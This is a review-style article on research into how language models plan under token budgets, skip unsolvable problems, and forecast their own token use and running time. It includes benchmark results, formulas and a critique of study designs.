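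Under the advisory rule, the allowances have no effect. Each problem uses as many tokens as it did in the baseline run, and execution moves down the list and stops at the first problem that needs more tokens than remain in the budget. Under the binding rule, a problem earns its point only if the baseline answer was right and the allowance is at least as large as the number of tokens used in the baseline run. The whole allowance comes off the budget, even if the answer needed fewer tokens.

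The score compares the result with that of the best possible plan, chosen with full knowledge of the model's baseline results and costs, and with the average result of 1,000 random orderings of the pool.

efficiency = (achieved − random) / (best − random)

A score of 1 matches the best plan, 0 matches random ordering, and a negative score is worse than random. Suppose a pool has five problems and the budget is 500 tokens.

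| Problem | Baseline cost | Solved in the baseline run? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Yes |
| B | 200 | Yes |
| C | 300 | No |
| D | 400 | Yes |
| E | 1,000 | No |

The best plan solves two problems, for example A and B, because all three solvable problems together would take 700 tokens. Attempting the problems in random order solves 0.9 on average. The average is 1.5 when A comes first, 1.25 when B or D does, 0.5 when C does, and zero when E does.

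Under the advisory rule, an agent that follows the order C, A, B uses 300 tokens on C without solving it, then solves A with 100. B needs 200 tokens and only 100 are left, so execution stops with one problem solved. The efficiency is (1 − 0.9) / (2 − 0.9) = 0.09. If the plan starts with E, execution stops at once with no problems solved, and the efficiency is −0.9 / 1.1 = −0.82.

Under the binding rule, a plan with a good order can still score badly. A plan that lists A and B, the right problems, with allowances of 80 and 150 tokens also scores −0.82, because both allowances are too small. With 250 tokens for each, it would have scored 1.

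The lowest possible score depends on how well random ordering does. If random ordering earns half as many points as the best plan, a model that solves nothing scores −1. If it earns three quarters as many, that model scores −3. Random ordering does better as the budget grows, so very negative scores at large budgets don't necessarily mean worse planning. Al Nazi and Dipta therefore also report the share of the best plan's points that each model missed.

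### Planning with advisory allowances

The researchers tested 20 models, ten of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 30 configurations. The problems came from competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench) and Humanity's Last Exam.

With half the baseline budget and advisory allowances, average efficiency was 0.10. The plans missed about half of the best plan's points and were barely better than random ordering. The table gives the advisory score, then the binding score, from a single planning run for five of the configurations.

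| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, reasoning off | 0.76 / −0.71 | 0.68 / −0.82 | 0.88 / −0.62 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 0.54 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3, reasoning on | 0.69 / −1.11 | 0.44 / −1.06 | −0.69 / −0.94 | 0.49 / −0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning on | 0.19 / −0.36 | −0.11 / −0.69 | −0.80 / −0.93 | 0.47 / 0.27 |
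| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | −0.20 / −0.73 | 0.21 / −0.44 | 0.33 / −0.62 | 0.37 / 0.23 |

Al Nazi and Dipta conclude that doing well in one subject does not consistently carry over to the others. No configuration led in all four subjects, and DeepSeek V3 planned well in mathematics but much worse than random in programming. Their results also show signs of a more general skill. Only ten of the 30 configurations in this run beat random ordering in programming, and nine of those ten also beat it in the other three subjects.

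The scores for Humanity's Last Exam are misleadingly high. They average 0.35 across the configurations in this run. In the other three subjects, the average model was close to random, scoring 0.10 in mathematics, 0.06 in science and −0.11 in programming. If a model solved nothing in a pool during its baseline run, the paper gives any plan for that pool a perfect score, since no plan could have done better. The models solved only 1% to 8% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions, so there must have been many such pools. GLM 5.1 with reasoning off solved about 1%. If those successes fell at random, about three quarters of its pools would contain none, which would be enough to explain its score of 0.71 without any skill at planning.

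In one test in the budget sweep, the budget equals the total number of tokens used in the baseline run. Under the advisory rule everything then fits, so listing all the problems in any order earns every available point. The plans still missed 29% of the points, all because they left out problems the model had solved in the baseline run. This isn't necessarily bad judgement, because nobody told the models that the budget was sufficient and the prompt invited them to leave problems out. But under the advisory rule a problem at the end of the list can't lower the score, so even a cautious planner should have listed everything and put the doubtful problems last.

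### Holding models to their own allowances

When the allowances became binding, average efficiency at half budget fell from 0.10 to −0.60, and the share of points missed rose from 50% to 88%. Plans scored worse under this rule in 118 of 120 comparisons. In the single planning run, only 12 of 119 scores under the binding rule were better than random, and seven of those were on Humanity's Last Exam. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off beat random in all four subjects. With reasoning on, it scored below random in all of them.

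The comparison with random ordering is unfair for the binding score. The random plans in the formula always follow the advisory rule, so they never lose a point because an allowance was too small. A negative binding score therefore shows that a model would have done better with a random order and no allowances, not that it set its allowances worse than chance.

To measure how much the allowances lowered the score, Al Nazi and Dipta replaced them while keeping each plan's problems, order and total budget. Giving each problem its actual baseline token use plus 20% recovered 89% of the difference between the advisory and binding scores. Dividing the budget equally among the chosen problems, which requires no knowledge of the problems or the model, recovered 57%.

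Ten configurations also planned for pools containing only problems the model had solved in its baseline run. Binding scores were still negative in 66 of 71 pools. The models must have failed mainly by misjudging how long their own answers would be, since none of these problems was beyond their ability.

Whether this counts as poor self-knowledge is debatable. A model could predict exactly which problems it can solve and still fail to predict that its typical answer runs to several thousand tokens. The planning prompt gives no examples of past answer lengths, and there is little reason to expect a model to remember them. How well models forecast their token use is a separate question, but here a single bad estimate of typical length can make an otherwise good plan worthless.

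The binding rule also assumes that a model would write the same answer whatever its allowance, but a model might write a shorter answer if it knew its allowance was small. To test this, the researchers told each of three models the allowance it had set for itself and had it solve the problems again. Nothing cut the models off if they exceeded their allowances.

| Model | Correct without stated allowance | Correct with it | Answers within the allowance |
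|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.3% | 16.2% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.4% | 13.3% | 6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 8.8% | 17.1% | 16% |

Most of the models' answers exceeded the limits the models had set, so a strict harness would have cut them off. The models still got more answers right than at baseline. Al Nazi and Dipta think the instruction worked as a general reminder to be concise. GLM's accuracy in mathematics rose from 10% to 61%, which suggests that many of its baseline failures were long, wandering answers to problems it could solve.

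The binding score therefore reflects how accurately a model estimates its abilities and its typical answer length, and how well it keeps to a limit. Giving the model the lengths of its last twenty answers before it plans would help separate these factors. If its scores then rose sharply, the main problem would have been missing information, which a harness can easily supply.

How much the binding score matters also depends on the harness. Some harnesses stop a coding agent at a fixed cost per task. When SWE-agent does this, it submits whatever edits the agent has already made. A nearly finished repair might pass the tests, whereas in this benchmark an answer one token over its allowance gets no credit.

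### Reasoning mode and planning

Reasoning mode generally made the models better at solving problems. All ten models tested with and without it improved in science, and eight improved in mathematics, although six got slightly worse at programming. The effect of reasoning mode on planning was much less consistent. In the single planning run at half budget, advisory efficiency rose for nine of the ten models in science, but for only four in mathematics, three in programming and four on Humanity's Last Exam. In an extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in mathematics rose from 28% to 62% with reasoning on, while its planning efficiency fell from 0.54 to 0.03.

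Under the binding rule, reasoning mode lowered the score in 32 of the 40 comparisons, probably because the extended reasoning counts towards the token budget and its length is hard for a model to predict from the problem alone.

### Weak points of the design

All scoring relies on one baseline run per problem, even though the same model can use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem from one run to the next. In the example, if problem D had taken 150 tokens instead of 400, the best plan would have solved three problems instead of two. A model might also solve a problem near the limit of its ability in one run and fail it in the next. The researchers sampled up to three plans per configuration but scored them all against the same baseline records.

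In a small side experiment, Gemini, Kimi and GLM worked through six pools of problems from scratch and could revise their plans as they went. In three of the six pools, they solved more problems than the supposedly best plan. Revising the plan helped Kimi and GLM, but Gemini's average fell from 7.5 problems solved to 6. Replanning also used three times as many tokens on average as solving the problems did.

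The stopping rule fairly describes an agent with only an overall budget. The tokens needed for problem E aren't known in advance, so an agent with no limit on each problem would start on E, use all 500 tokens of its budget on a problem that needs 1,000, and have nothing left for the others. The rule does make the score depend heavily on the first few choices, because one expensive problem near the top of the list prevents the agent from solving anything below it. In the example, a harness that skipped E and carried on would have solved A and B and scored 1 instead of −0.82.

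The mathematics scores are particularly noisy because they average at most two pools per run. The selection of models is also limited: it includes Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and many small open-weight models, but none of the largest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Those models might do considerably better, because in the Qwen 3.5 family, with reasoning off, planning improved in all four subjects as the standard models grew from 4 to 9 to 27 billion parameters. However, planning did not improve steadily with size in the older Qwen 2.5 family.

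### Leaving out problems that nobody can solve

A planner should skip problems it can't solve, and the clearest case is a question that has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing such questions and tests whether 20 models decline to give a definite answer. Some of these questions lack necessary information, some rest on a false premise, and others ask about things nobody knows. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones, and training a model to reason made it abstain 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science.

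*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable, but still answer unsolvable ones instead of abstaining. This would be a failure of control rather than monitoring.

Al Nazi and Dipta mixed unanswerable science and mathematics questions from *AbstentionBench* into their pools of problems, in proportions ranging from a quarter to all of the pool. They counted an unanswerable question as detected if the model allocated no tokens to it. Of the four configurations in the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept a relatively high detection rate on both sets of questions, while GPT-OSS 20B detected few. When every question in the pool was unanswerable, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B still allocated tokens to nearly all of them.

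Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode, detected more of the planted questions than the newer Qwen 3 32B, which ran with reasoning on. This was true on both sets of questions, whatever the share of planted ones. The two models also differ in their training data and much else, so reasoning may not be the cause, though the *AbstentionBench* result would suggest it is.

A larger comparison in the revised paper avoids this problem by running the same ten models on the science questions with reasoning on and off. A planted question counts as detected if the model leaves it off the list. Average detection was 26% with reasoning off and 47% with it on, and eight of the ten models improved.

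A model could also raise its detection rate by leaving out more of everything. The researchers therefore combined detection with coverage, the share of answerable questions that the model kept:

combined score = detection + coverage − 1

A model scores 0 if it lists every question, which gives a detection rate of 0 and coverage of 1, or if it lists none. A model that leaves out 60% of the planted questions and keeps 80% of the real ones scores 0.4. All ten models had a higher combined score with reasoning on, which is good evidence that reasoning helped them distinguish planted questions from real ones.

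This need not contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared models before and after reasoning training, whereas the ten models had the same training in both modes. The tasks also differ, and it may be easier for a model to leave one question off a list of thirty than to tell a user that the only question they asked has no answer. A direct test would give the same models the same unanswerable questions, both in a list and alone.

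The detection rates probably underestimate how well the models can identify unanswerable questions. The budget in this test equalled the baseline's full token use, so the models had less reason to be selective than they would with half as many tokens. A model could sensibly put a question last because it seemed unanswerable, but the larger comparison would still count this as a miss.

### Planning while solving

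Models might plan better if they could adjust as they worked, since people usually learn more about a problem's difficulty from working on it for a few minutes than from reading it. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. The models saw every question and its point value at the start. They could work in any order, skip questions and return to them. They gave their final answers afterwards, and these did not count against the budget.

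The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared on the page. The rank correlation between a question's position and the order in which models worked on it was 0.68, where 1 would mean strictly in order. They also spent fewer tokens on later questions, and this pattern was stronger in longer exams, with a correlation of −0.17 for five questions and −0.48 for twenty.

Working in order is reasonable when all the questions look alike, but these models also did so when there were clear reasons not to. In one version of the exam, each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15. The correlation between a question's value and the number of tokens the models used on it was 0.00 with five questions and only 0.11 with twenty.

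The models left more questions without a serious attempt on longer exams. Fan and colleagues counted a question as seriously attempted if the model used at least 200 tokens on it or worked on it in at least two separate stretches. The five smaller open-weight models attempted an average of 4 questions out of 5, but only 8.1 out of 20. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a newer model, attempted nearly the same number on a 10-question exam (4.5) as on a 20-question exam (4.7).

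Harder questions received more tokens, but mostly in short exams. The correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 with five questions to 0.11 with twenty. Fan and colleagues infer that models don't set aside tokens for hard questions in advance, but keep going once they have started one. Telling the models to plan how they used the budget made them spread it over more questions, but did not make them favour the valuable ones.

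The token counts for each question are approximate. The researchers assigned each stretch of working to the most recently labelled question, so any working that a model did not label would count towards the wrong one. This error is unlikely to explain why models ignored the point values. The results also make it less likely that the poor plans in *TRIAGE* resulted only from its format, because these models could change course but rarely did.

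### Training a model to skip

Training can improve this behaviour, at least on a small scale. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models exams of three mathematics problems with a total budget of 1,024 or 512 tokens. A typical exam combined a school word problem, a harder competition problem and a very hard one from AIME. The model saw all three at once but had to answer them in order. It could skip a problem but not return to it, and the harness cut it off when the budget ran out.

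The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, in two stages. They first taught it to label each problem, before solving it, as needing fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or as not worth attempting. They based the training labels on the model's sampled answers, and marked a problem as not worth attempting if every sample failed. In the second stage, the model practised on whole exams with a 1,024-token budget, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. It earned a point for a problem only if its answer was right and the answer's length matched the label.

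In one exam with a 512-token budget, the first problem asked for the area of a complicated heptagon. The trained model skipped it and then solved the other two, a one-line trigonometry question and a word problem about a frog travelling home.

The table shows the average number of problems solved out of three. The "hard" exams contain the same problems as the "medium" exams, but the difficult ones tend to come earlier.

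| Training | Medium, 1,024 tokens | Medium, 512 | Hard, 1,024 | Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning for correct answers, no length labels | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning for correct answers | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.93 |

On the hard exams with 512 tokens, the full method raised the score from 0.15 to 0.93. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 417%, which compares 0.93 with 0.18, the best prompting method's score with the same model. That difference is three quarters of a problem per exam.

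Most of the improvement came from the later problems. On those exams, accuracy rose from 7% to 11% on the first problem, from 6% to 39% on the second, and from 2% to 43% on the third. The untrained model had been using up its budget before it reached the later problems.

However, most of this gain did not require the model to forecast anything. Ordinary fine-tuning for correct answers, without length labels, raised the score to 0.76, probably by teaching the model to answer briefly and in the right format. At 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training, rewarding only correctness scored higher than the full method. The length labels helped only at 512 tokens, which suggests that they made the model better at handling a tighter budget than it had trained with.

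More capable models also struggled with tight budgets. Without special training, GPT-4o-mini solved 1.27 problems on the hard exams with 1,024 tokens, more than the trained model, but only 0.32 with 512 tokens.

The reward also leaves some doubt about what the model learned. The model can match its label either by predicting its answer's length correctly or by stretching or trimming the answer to fit, and it earns the same reward either way. An agent on a budget could use either ability, but trimming would be harder when fixing a software bug, where the number of tokens needed depends largely on what the agent finds in the code.

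## Forecasting token use

A coding agent uses most of its tokens on reading, whereas a model solving a maths problem uses most of them on its own working. The agent reads the same text many times, which makes its token use large and hard to predict. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured agents' token use and tested whether the agents could forecast it. They ran eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, four times each.

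### Why the bill is hard to foresee

At every step, the harness sends the model the whole history of the run, including every file the agent has opened, every test result and everything the model has written. Suppose a run has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the last. In total it reads 210,000 tokens, although the finished history is only 20,000 tokens long. Over 40 such steps it would read 820,000, so an agent that expects 20 steps and takes 40 underestimates its reading by a factor of nearly four.

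Token use also depends on when the agent opens a file. If it opens a 5,000-token log at step 2 of 20, the model rereads the log at each of the 18 later steps, which adds 90,000 tokens. Opening the same log at step 18 adds only 10,000.

Providers reduce this cost by charging less for text the model has already processed. At the time of the study, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens of new input for GPT-5, $0.125 for repeated input and $10 for output. In the 20-step example, the discount cuts the cost of reading from 26 cents to 5 cents. Bai and colleagues found that even with such discounts, repeated input was the largest part of the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every phase of the work.

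Whether output or reading costs more depends on the prices and the length of the run. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that output made up only 2.7% of the tokens in runs of the model Kimi K3 but 51% of the cost. Reading makes up a larger share of the cost in longer runs, because output grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while repeated reading grows with the square of that number.

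The harness also affects the cost. On the engineering tasks in *PLE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used an average of 27 million tokens per attempt in the harness Claude Code, at a cost of about $17. In another harness, Codex, an attempt cost about $35 and the scores were similar. An accurate forecast therefore has to account for the harness as well as the agent's own habits.

### How much the cost varies

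When the same model attempted the same task four times, it typically used about twice as many tokens in its highest-use run as in its lowest. The gap of up to thirtyfold cited in the study's abstract is the extreme.

Smékal measured the usual spread more precisely by repeating each of his settings 15 times, though with one model and only five tasks. The typical spread was a factor of 1.34, so about two thirds of runs used between 0.75 and 1.34 times the usual number of tokens. With that spread, the largest of four runs would use about 1.8 times as many tokens as the smallest, which fits the twofold gap well. A thirtyfold gap is far too large to fit this pattern and probably involves a run that went wrong in an unusual way, such as repeating the same steps or stopping almost at once.

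Much of this variation averages out over many tasks. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), the cost of running a whole set of coding tasks varied by only about 2% to 8% between repeats. A company can therefore predict the cost of fixing a few hundred bugs much more reliably than the cost of fixing one.

Differences between tasks are larger. In Bai and colleagues' study, the task that used the most tokens on average used about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest. Human judgements of difficulty predict these differences only weakly. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each task, which the researchers grouped into under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour. Kendall's tau between these ratings and token use was 0.32, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely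 and 0 means that they are unrelated. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

Three broad bands can't rank tasks within a band, so finer ratings might predict token use better. But there are also good reasons for a task's difficulty to differ between people and agents. A developer may spend an hour understanding mathematics that the model already knows, and an agent can use many tokens on a one-line fix if it has to search forty files to find the line.

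### What agents forecast before they start

In the forecasting test, the researchers gave each agent a bug report and its usual tools, and told it to estimate how many tokens a complete fix would use, but not to attempt the fix. The agent could read files, search the project and run the existing tests. It then had to estimate input and output tokens separately for each phase of the work. The instructions included a worked example of an agent exploring a project and predicting 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens.

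The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. That accounts for only about 15% of the variation in use. Input was generally harder to forecast than output, as expected, because a few extra steps add many input tokens. Kimi K2 was an exception and had the highest correlation for input, at 0.38. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the other models on both.

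These forecasts may be no better than the experts' rough time bands. Tau and an ordinary correlation are on different scales, but for bell-shaped data a tau of 0.32 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. Token counts are far from bell-shaped, so this comparison is loose.

All eight models also systematically underestimated their token use, especially for input. Their input forecasts stayed within a narrow range even for tasks that used millions of tokens. An agent that relied on such forecasts would start tasks without enough tokens to finish them. Overestimates can also do harm if they lead a model to give up on a problem it could solve.

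The agents' input forecasts may have been too low because they did not allow for repeated reading. The instructions defined input as all tokens sent to the model but did not explain that the harness sends the history again at every step. In the 20-step example, an agent that counted everything once would forecast 20,000 tokens instead of 210,000. If so, the agents misunderstood how input tokens are counted, and adding a sentence to the instructions might largely correct the error. This misunderstanding would not explain why the output forecasts were also too low, though by less.

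The worked example might also have biased the forecasts, since it gave the agents a number to start from. The researchers removed it and retested the two models that still followed the instructions, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The underestimates got worse and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. So the example was not causing the underestimates, and it seems to have helped by showing the agents roughly how many tokens such jobs use, which they apparently did not know. In *TRIAGE*, too, models had no record of their past answer lengths and set themselves allowances that were much too small.

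For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, forecasting token use cost more than twice as much as doing the task, presumably because they kept exploring the project. Forecasting cost about a third as much as the task for Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2. An agent could recover some of this cost by using what it had learned to fix the bug, but the researchers ran the forecasts separately from the fixes.

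### How much of the error is chance

No forecaster can predict random differences between runs of the same task. With the spread Smékal reports, about half of all runs would differ from the task's typical token use by 20% or more, so even a forecaster who knew that figure exactly would be off by at least that much on those runs.

But randomness of this size leaves room for much better correlations than 0.39. If a forecaster knew every task's typical cost, its correlation with the cost of single runs, measured on a logarithmic scale, would be

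highest correlation = √(B² / (B² + W²))

where B is the spread between tasks and W is the spread between runs of one task. A factor of 1.34 gives W = 0.29. If tasks differ from one another by a typical factor of two, B = 0.69 and the limit is 0.92. Even if they differ by a factor of only 1.5, it is about 0.81. The rare extreme runs would lower these limits when researchers correlate raw token counts, as Bai and colleagues did, though probably not to anywhere near 0.39.

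Chance cannot explain the underestimates either. A forecaster who aimed for each task's typical token use would be too low only about half the time.

Smékal's forecasting experiment supports this. He first predicted the cost of a new task using only the costs of four other tasks, and the correlation between his predictions and the costs of individual runs was 0.08. When he also used the cost of one trial run of the new task, made at a low reasoning setting for an average of 11 cents, the correlation rose to 0.72. The randomness between runs was the same in both cases.

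The 0.72 is not directly comparable with Bai and colleagues' figures. Smékal's five tasks had median costs ranging from $0.11 to $1.16, so a forecaster could do well by telling cheap tasks from expensive ones. A trial run also differs from most forecasts because it may fix the bug. Trial runs are most useful for pricing a job that a company will repeat, or for deciding whether to pay for a higher reasoning setting.

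The result shows that a task takes a fairly stable number of tokens, which agents fail to predict. It doesn't show that the agents lack self-knowledge, because some of the token use depends on facts that nobody could know before starting, such as a second fault hidden behind the first. On this evidence, chance accounts for the smaller part of the prediction error, and the larger part comes from some mixture of hidden facts about the task and the agent's ignorance of its own habits.

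### Updating the forecast during a run

If hidden facts are a large part of the problem, forecasts should improve as the agent uncovers them. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a predictor, separate from the agent, that revises its forecast after every call to the language model. The predictor is a set of statistical models trained on records of finished runs, and it uses no estimates from a language model. Its forecasts are based on signs such as the length of the last input, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of recent calls without progress.

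TokenCast describes any stretch of a run with three numbers: the number of calls n, the growth in the history g, and the remaining cost b. If the history is L tokens long at the start of the stretch, then

tokens used = n × L + b

When a second stretch of steps follows the first, each of its calls also rereads the tokens the first stretch added to the history. This extra reading equals the number of calls in the second stretch times the number of tokens added in the first. In the 20-step example, the first ten steps read 55,000 tokens and add 10,000 to the history. The last ten would also read 55,000 if they started afresh, but each rereads the earlier 10,000, so they read 155,000 in total.

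In one run, Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about a long document and save the answer in a file. It had the answer after one call, but could not create the file because a placeholder with the same name already existed. It needed five more calls to inspect the placeholder, replace it and check the result, and it read the document again in each one. The run used 6 × 129,714 + 9,181 = 787,465 tokens in total. TokenCast had forecast 526,000 at the start and raised its forecast to 835,000 as soon as the file operation failed.

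Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast with agents' forecasts of their own token use, and with a constant forecast equal to the median use in the training runs. The table gives the average error on SWE-bench Verified in thousands of tokens. Forecasts made before a run are for its total use, and those made during it are for the remaining use.

| Model | Before: constant | Before: agent | Before: TokenCast | During: constant | During: agent | During: TokenCast |
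|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179 | 152 | 144 | 130 | 126 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 | 133 | 122 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 | 151 | 132 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 | 177 | 158 | 106 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 284 | 221 | 192 | 198 | 173 | 124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 | 265 | 272 | 218 | 214 | 152 |

Before the run, the agents forecast token use about as well as TokenCast, a predictor trained on past runs. Across four benchmarks and six models, the agents had the smaller error in 13 of 24 comparisons. This suggests much of the initial error comes from missing information, since training on past runs did not remove it either. The evidence is not conclusive, because TokenCast learned from fewer than 60 SWE-bench tasks at a time and might improve with more.

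During the run, TokenCast's forecasts were much more accurate than the agents' own for every model. The agents' forecasts were only 2% to 13% better than the constant, compared with 12% to 22% before the run. The agents made little use of the record of the run so far, much as those in Barkan and colleagues' experiment mostly failed to improve their success forecasts as they worked. The agents are less likely here to have forecast poorly because they didn't know that later calls would reread earlier material, since Ouyang and colleagues told them this in the instructions.

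The agents were also too sure of their estimates. The researchers asked for ranges that should contain the true total 90% of the time. Of the ranges given before the run, the agents' contained it 53% of the time and TokenCast's 82%. TokenCast's ranges were about twice as wide, and the researchers had used other tasks to adjust them but had not adjusted the agents' ranges.

TokenCast's advantage depends on having records of similar work. On a separate set of assistant tasks, its error in forecasting the remaining tokens was 47% larger than the agents' without training on any tasks of that type, and 15% smaller after training on 20 of them. An agent's own forecast is therefore most useful for unfamiliar work, while a company that has already run a few dozen similar jobs would get better forecasts from its records.

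Frequent self-forecasts also use many tokens. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs under seven token budgets, stopping a run when a forecast put it over budget. When the agent made the forecasts, they used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, compared with 134,000 for the work itself. TokenCast's forecasts took about 33 milliseconds of computing per run. Stopping runs based on these forecasts used 21% fewer tokens than cutting runs off at the budget, and the same share of runs finished. A run counted as finished if it reached its recorded end, whether or not the agent fixed the bug.

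### Expensive runs and hopeless tasks

Using more tokens on a task did not reliably improve the chance of success. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs of a task by cost, the second-cheapest run was somewhat more likely to succeed than the cheapest, but the two most expensive runs did little better than the second-cheapest.

In the runs that used many tokens, agents went back to view or edit the same files much more often. For the models with the highest use, such as Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, about half of all file actions were repeats. Some of this is surely waste, and every unnecessary look at a file lengthens the history for all later steps. But some repetition is a normal part of programming, such as editing a file again after running a test. Agents that struggle to find a bug will do more of this, so the repetition may be a result of the task's difficulty as well as a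 cause of high token use.

Bai and colleagues also compared the 230 tasks that every model solved with the 100 that every model failed. Models generally used more tokens on the failed tasks. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. The researchers suggest that models cannot reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop.

The comparison can't establish this. The 100 tasks are presumably harder, and even an agent with perfect judgement would spend longer on hard tasks than on easy ones. The tasks may also be solvable, although none of these eight models solved them. An agent could also work for a long time, submit a wrong patch and believe that it had succeeded, because it never sees the tests that decide the result. That agent would have misjudged its patch rather than persisted with a task it should have seen was hopeless. Even GPT-5's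 small increase could come from either stopping sensibly or submitting wrong patches quickly.

A better test is to ask agents about their prospects while they work. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on software bugs, search questions, box-pushing puzzles and warehouse management. They replayed each run to the same model and asked it at every turn either to estimate how much more of the budget it would need or to declare the task impossible. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the run. These results support Bai and colleagues' suspicion much better than the token totals do, although some of these runs failed only because they exceeded a limit on tokens or turns.

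The models did recognise some failures in time to save tokens. They declared the task impossible in 37% to 58% of their failed runs. Stopping at the first such declaration would have saved 28% of the tokens in failed runs for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64% for GPT-5.2 Instant, but it would have lowered the five models' success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings leave out the tokens needed to query the model at every turn, which in Ouyang and colleagues' replay exceeded the tokens used for the work itself. A harness could query the model less often, such as only when an outside predictor forecasts that the run will go over budget.

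## Estimating running time

A token forecast predicts what a job will cost but not when it will finish. An agent needs some idea of how fast it works if it is to meet a deadline or notice that a ten-minute job has taken an hour. Most of the evidence on whether agents have this comes from one team. The team reported its early experiments in a forum post, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* (August 2026), the same study in which agents graded the programs they had rebuilt. The full paper, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), followed in October with newer models and some corrections.

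### What a model can know about time

Nothing in a language model's calculations measures the seconds between one token and the next. Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model can learn from its training data how long tasks take people, and can get the current time from the prompt if someone includes it. But it cannot measure its own speed or how long it has been generating text. Generating 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through a provider's servers, or 20 on a home graphics card, and the model has no information about which applies.

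An agent also spends time waiting for its tools, and how much depends on the job. In the August study, the models' thinking and writing took more than 80% of the running time. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed Claude Code agents as they built 11 features for his phone app in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time. The agents spent the rest on tests, builds and other tool calls, and waiting for the next message.

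Agents do have clues to their running time. Test programs print lines such as "Finished in 2.34s", file listings show when each file last changed, and logs include dates. An agent can work out roughly how long it has been running by comparing an early file listing with a late one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found such clues in every transcript they examined, but an agent has to look for them. *Why can't agents tell the time?* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) describes an agent that reported using about fifty minutes of a ninety-minute session when only four minutes had passed.

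### Forecasts before the work

The August study began with ProgramBench, the benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. Each agent had to estimate, in the first line of its output, how many minutes the job would take.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 99 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Average running time | 85 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Range of running times | 10–177 minutes | 5–38 minutes |
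| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
| Compression exponent | 0.24 | 0.19 |

On the averages, Opus looks like a good forecaster and GPT-5.5 a terrible one. The compression exponent shows that they were doing much the same thing. It is the exponent β in the curve that best fits a model's forecasts:

forecast = A × (running time)^β

If the exponent were 1, a job that takes ten times as long would get a forecast ten times as long, and if it were 0, every job would get the same forecast. At 0.24, a job that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only 1.7 times as long. Opus's longest run took nearly 18 times as long as its shortest, but the fitted forecast is only twice as long.

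Both models guessed roughly an hour and a half regardless of the program. Opus happens to work for about that long on average, so its guesses were about right, while GPT-5.5's were four times too long. When Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as inaccurate as GPT-5.5's. Selecting only the runs that turned out short makes any forecaster seem to overestimate, but this is unlikely to explain a fourfold overestimate.

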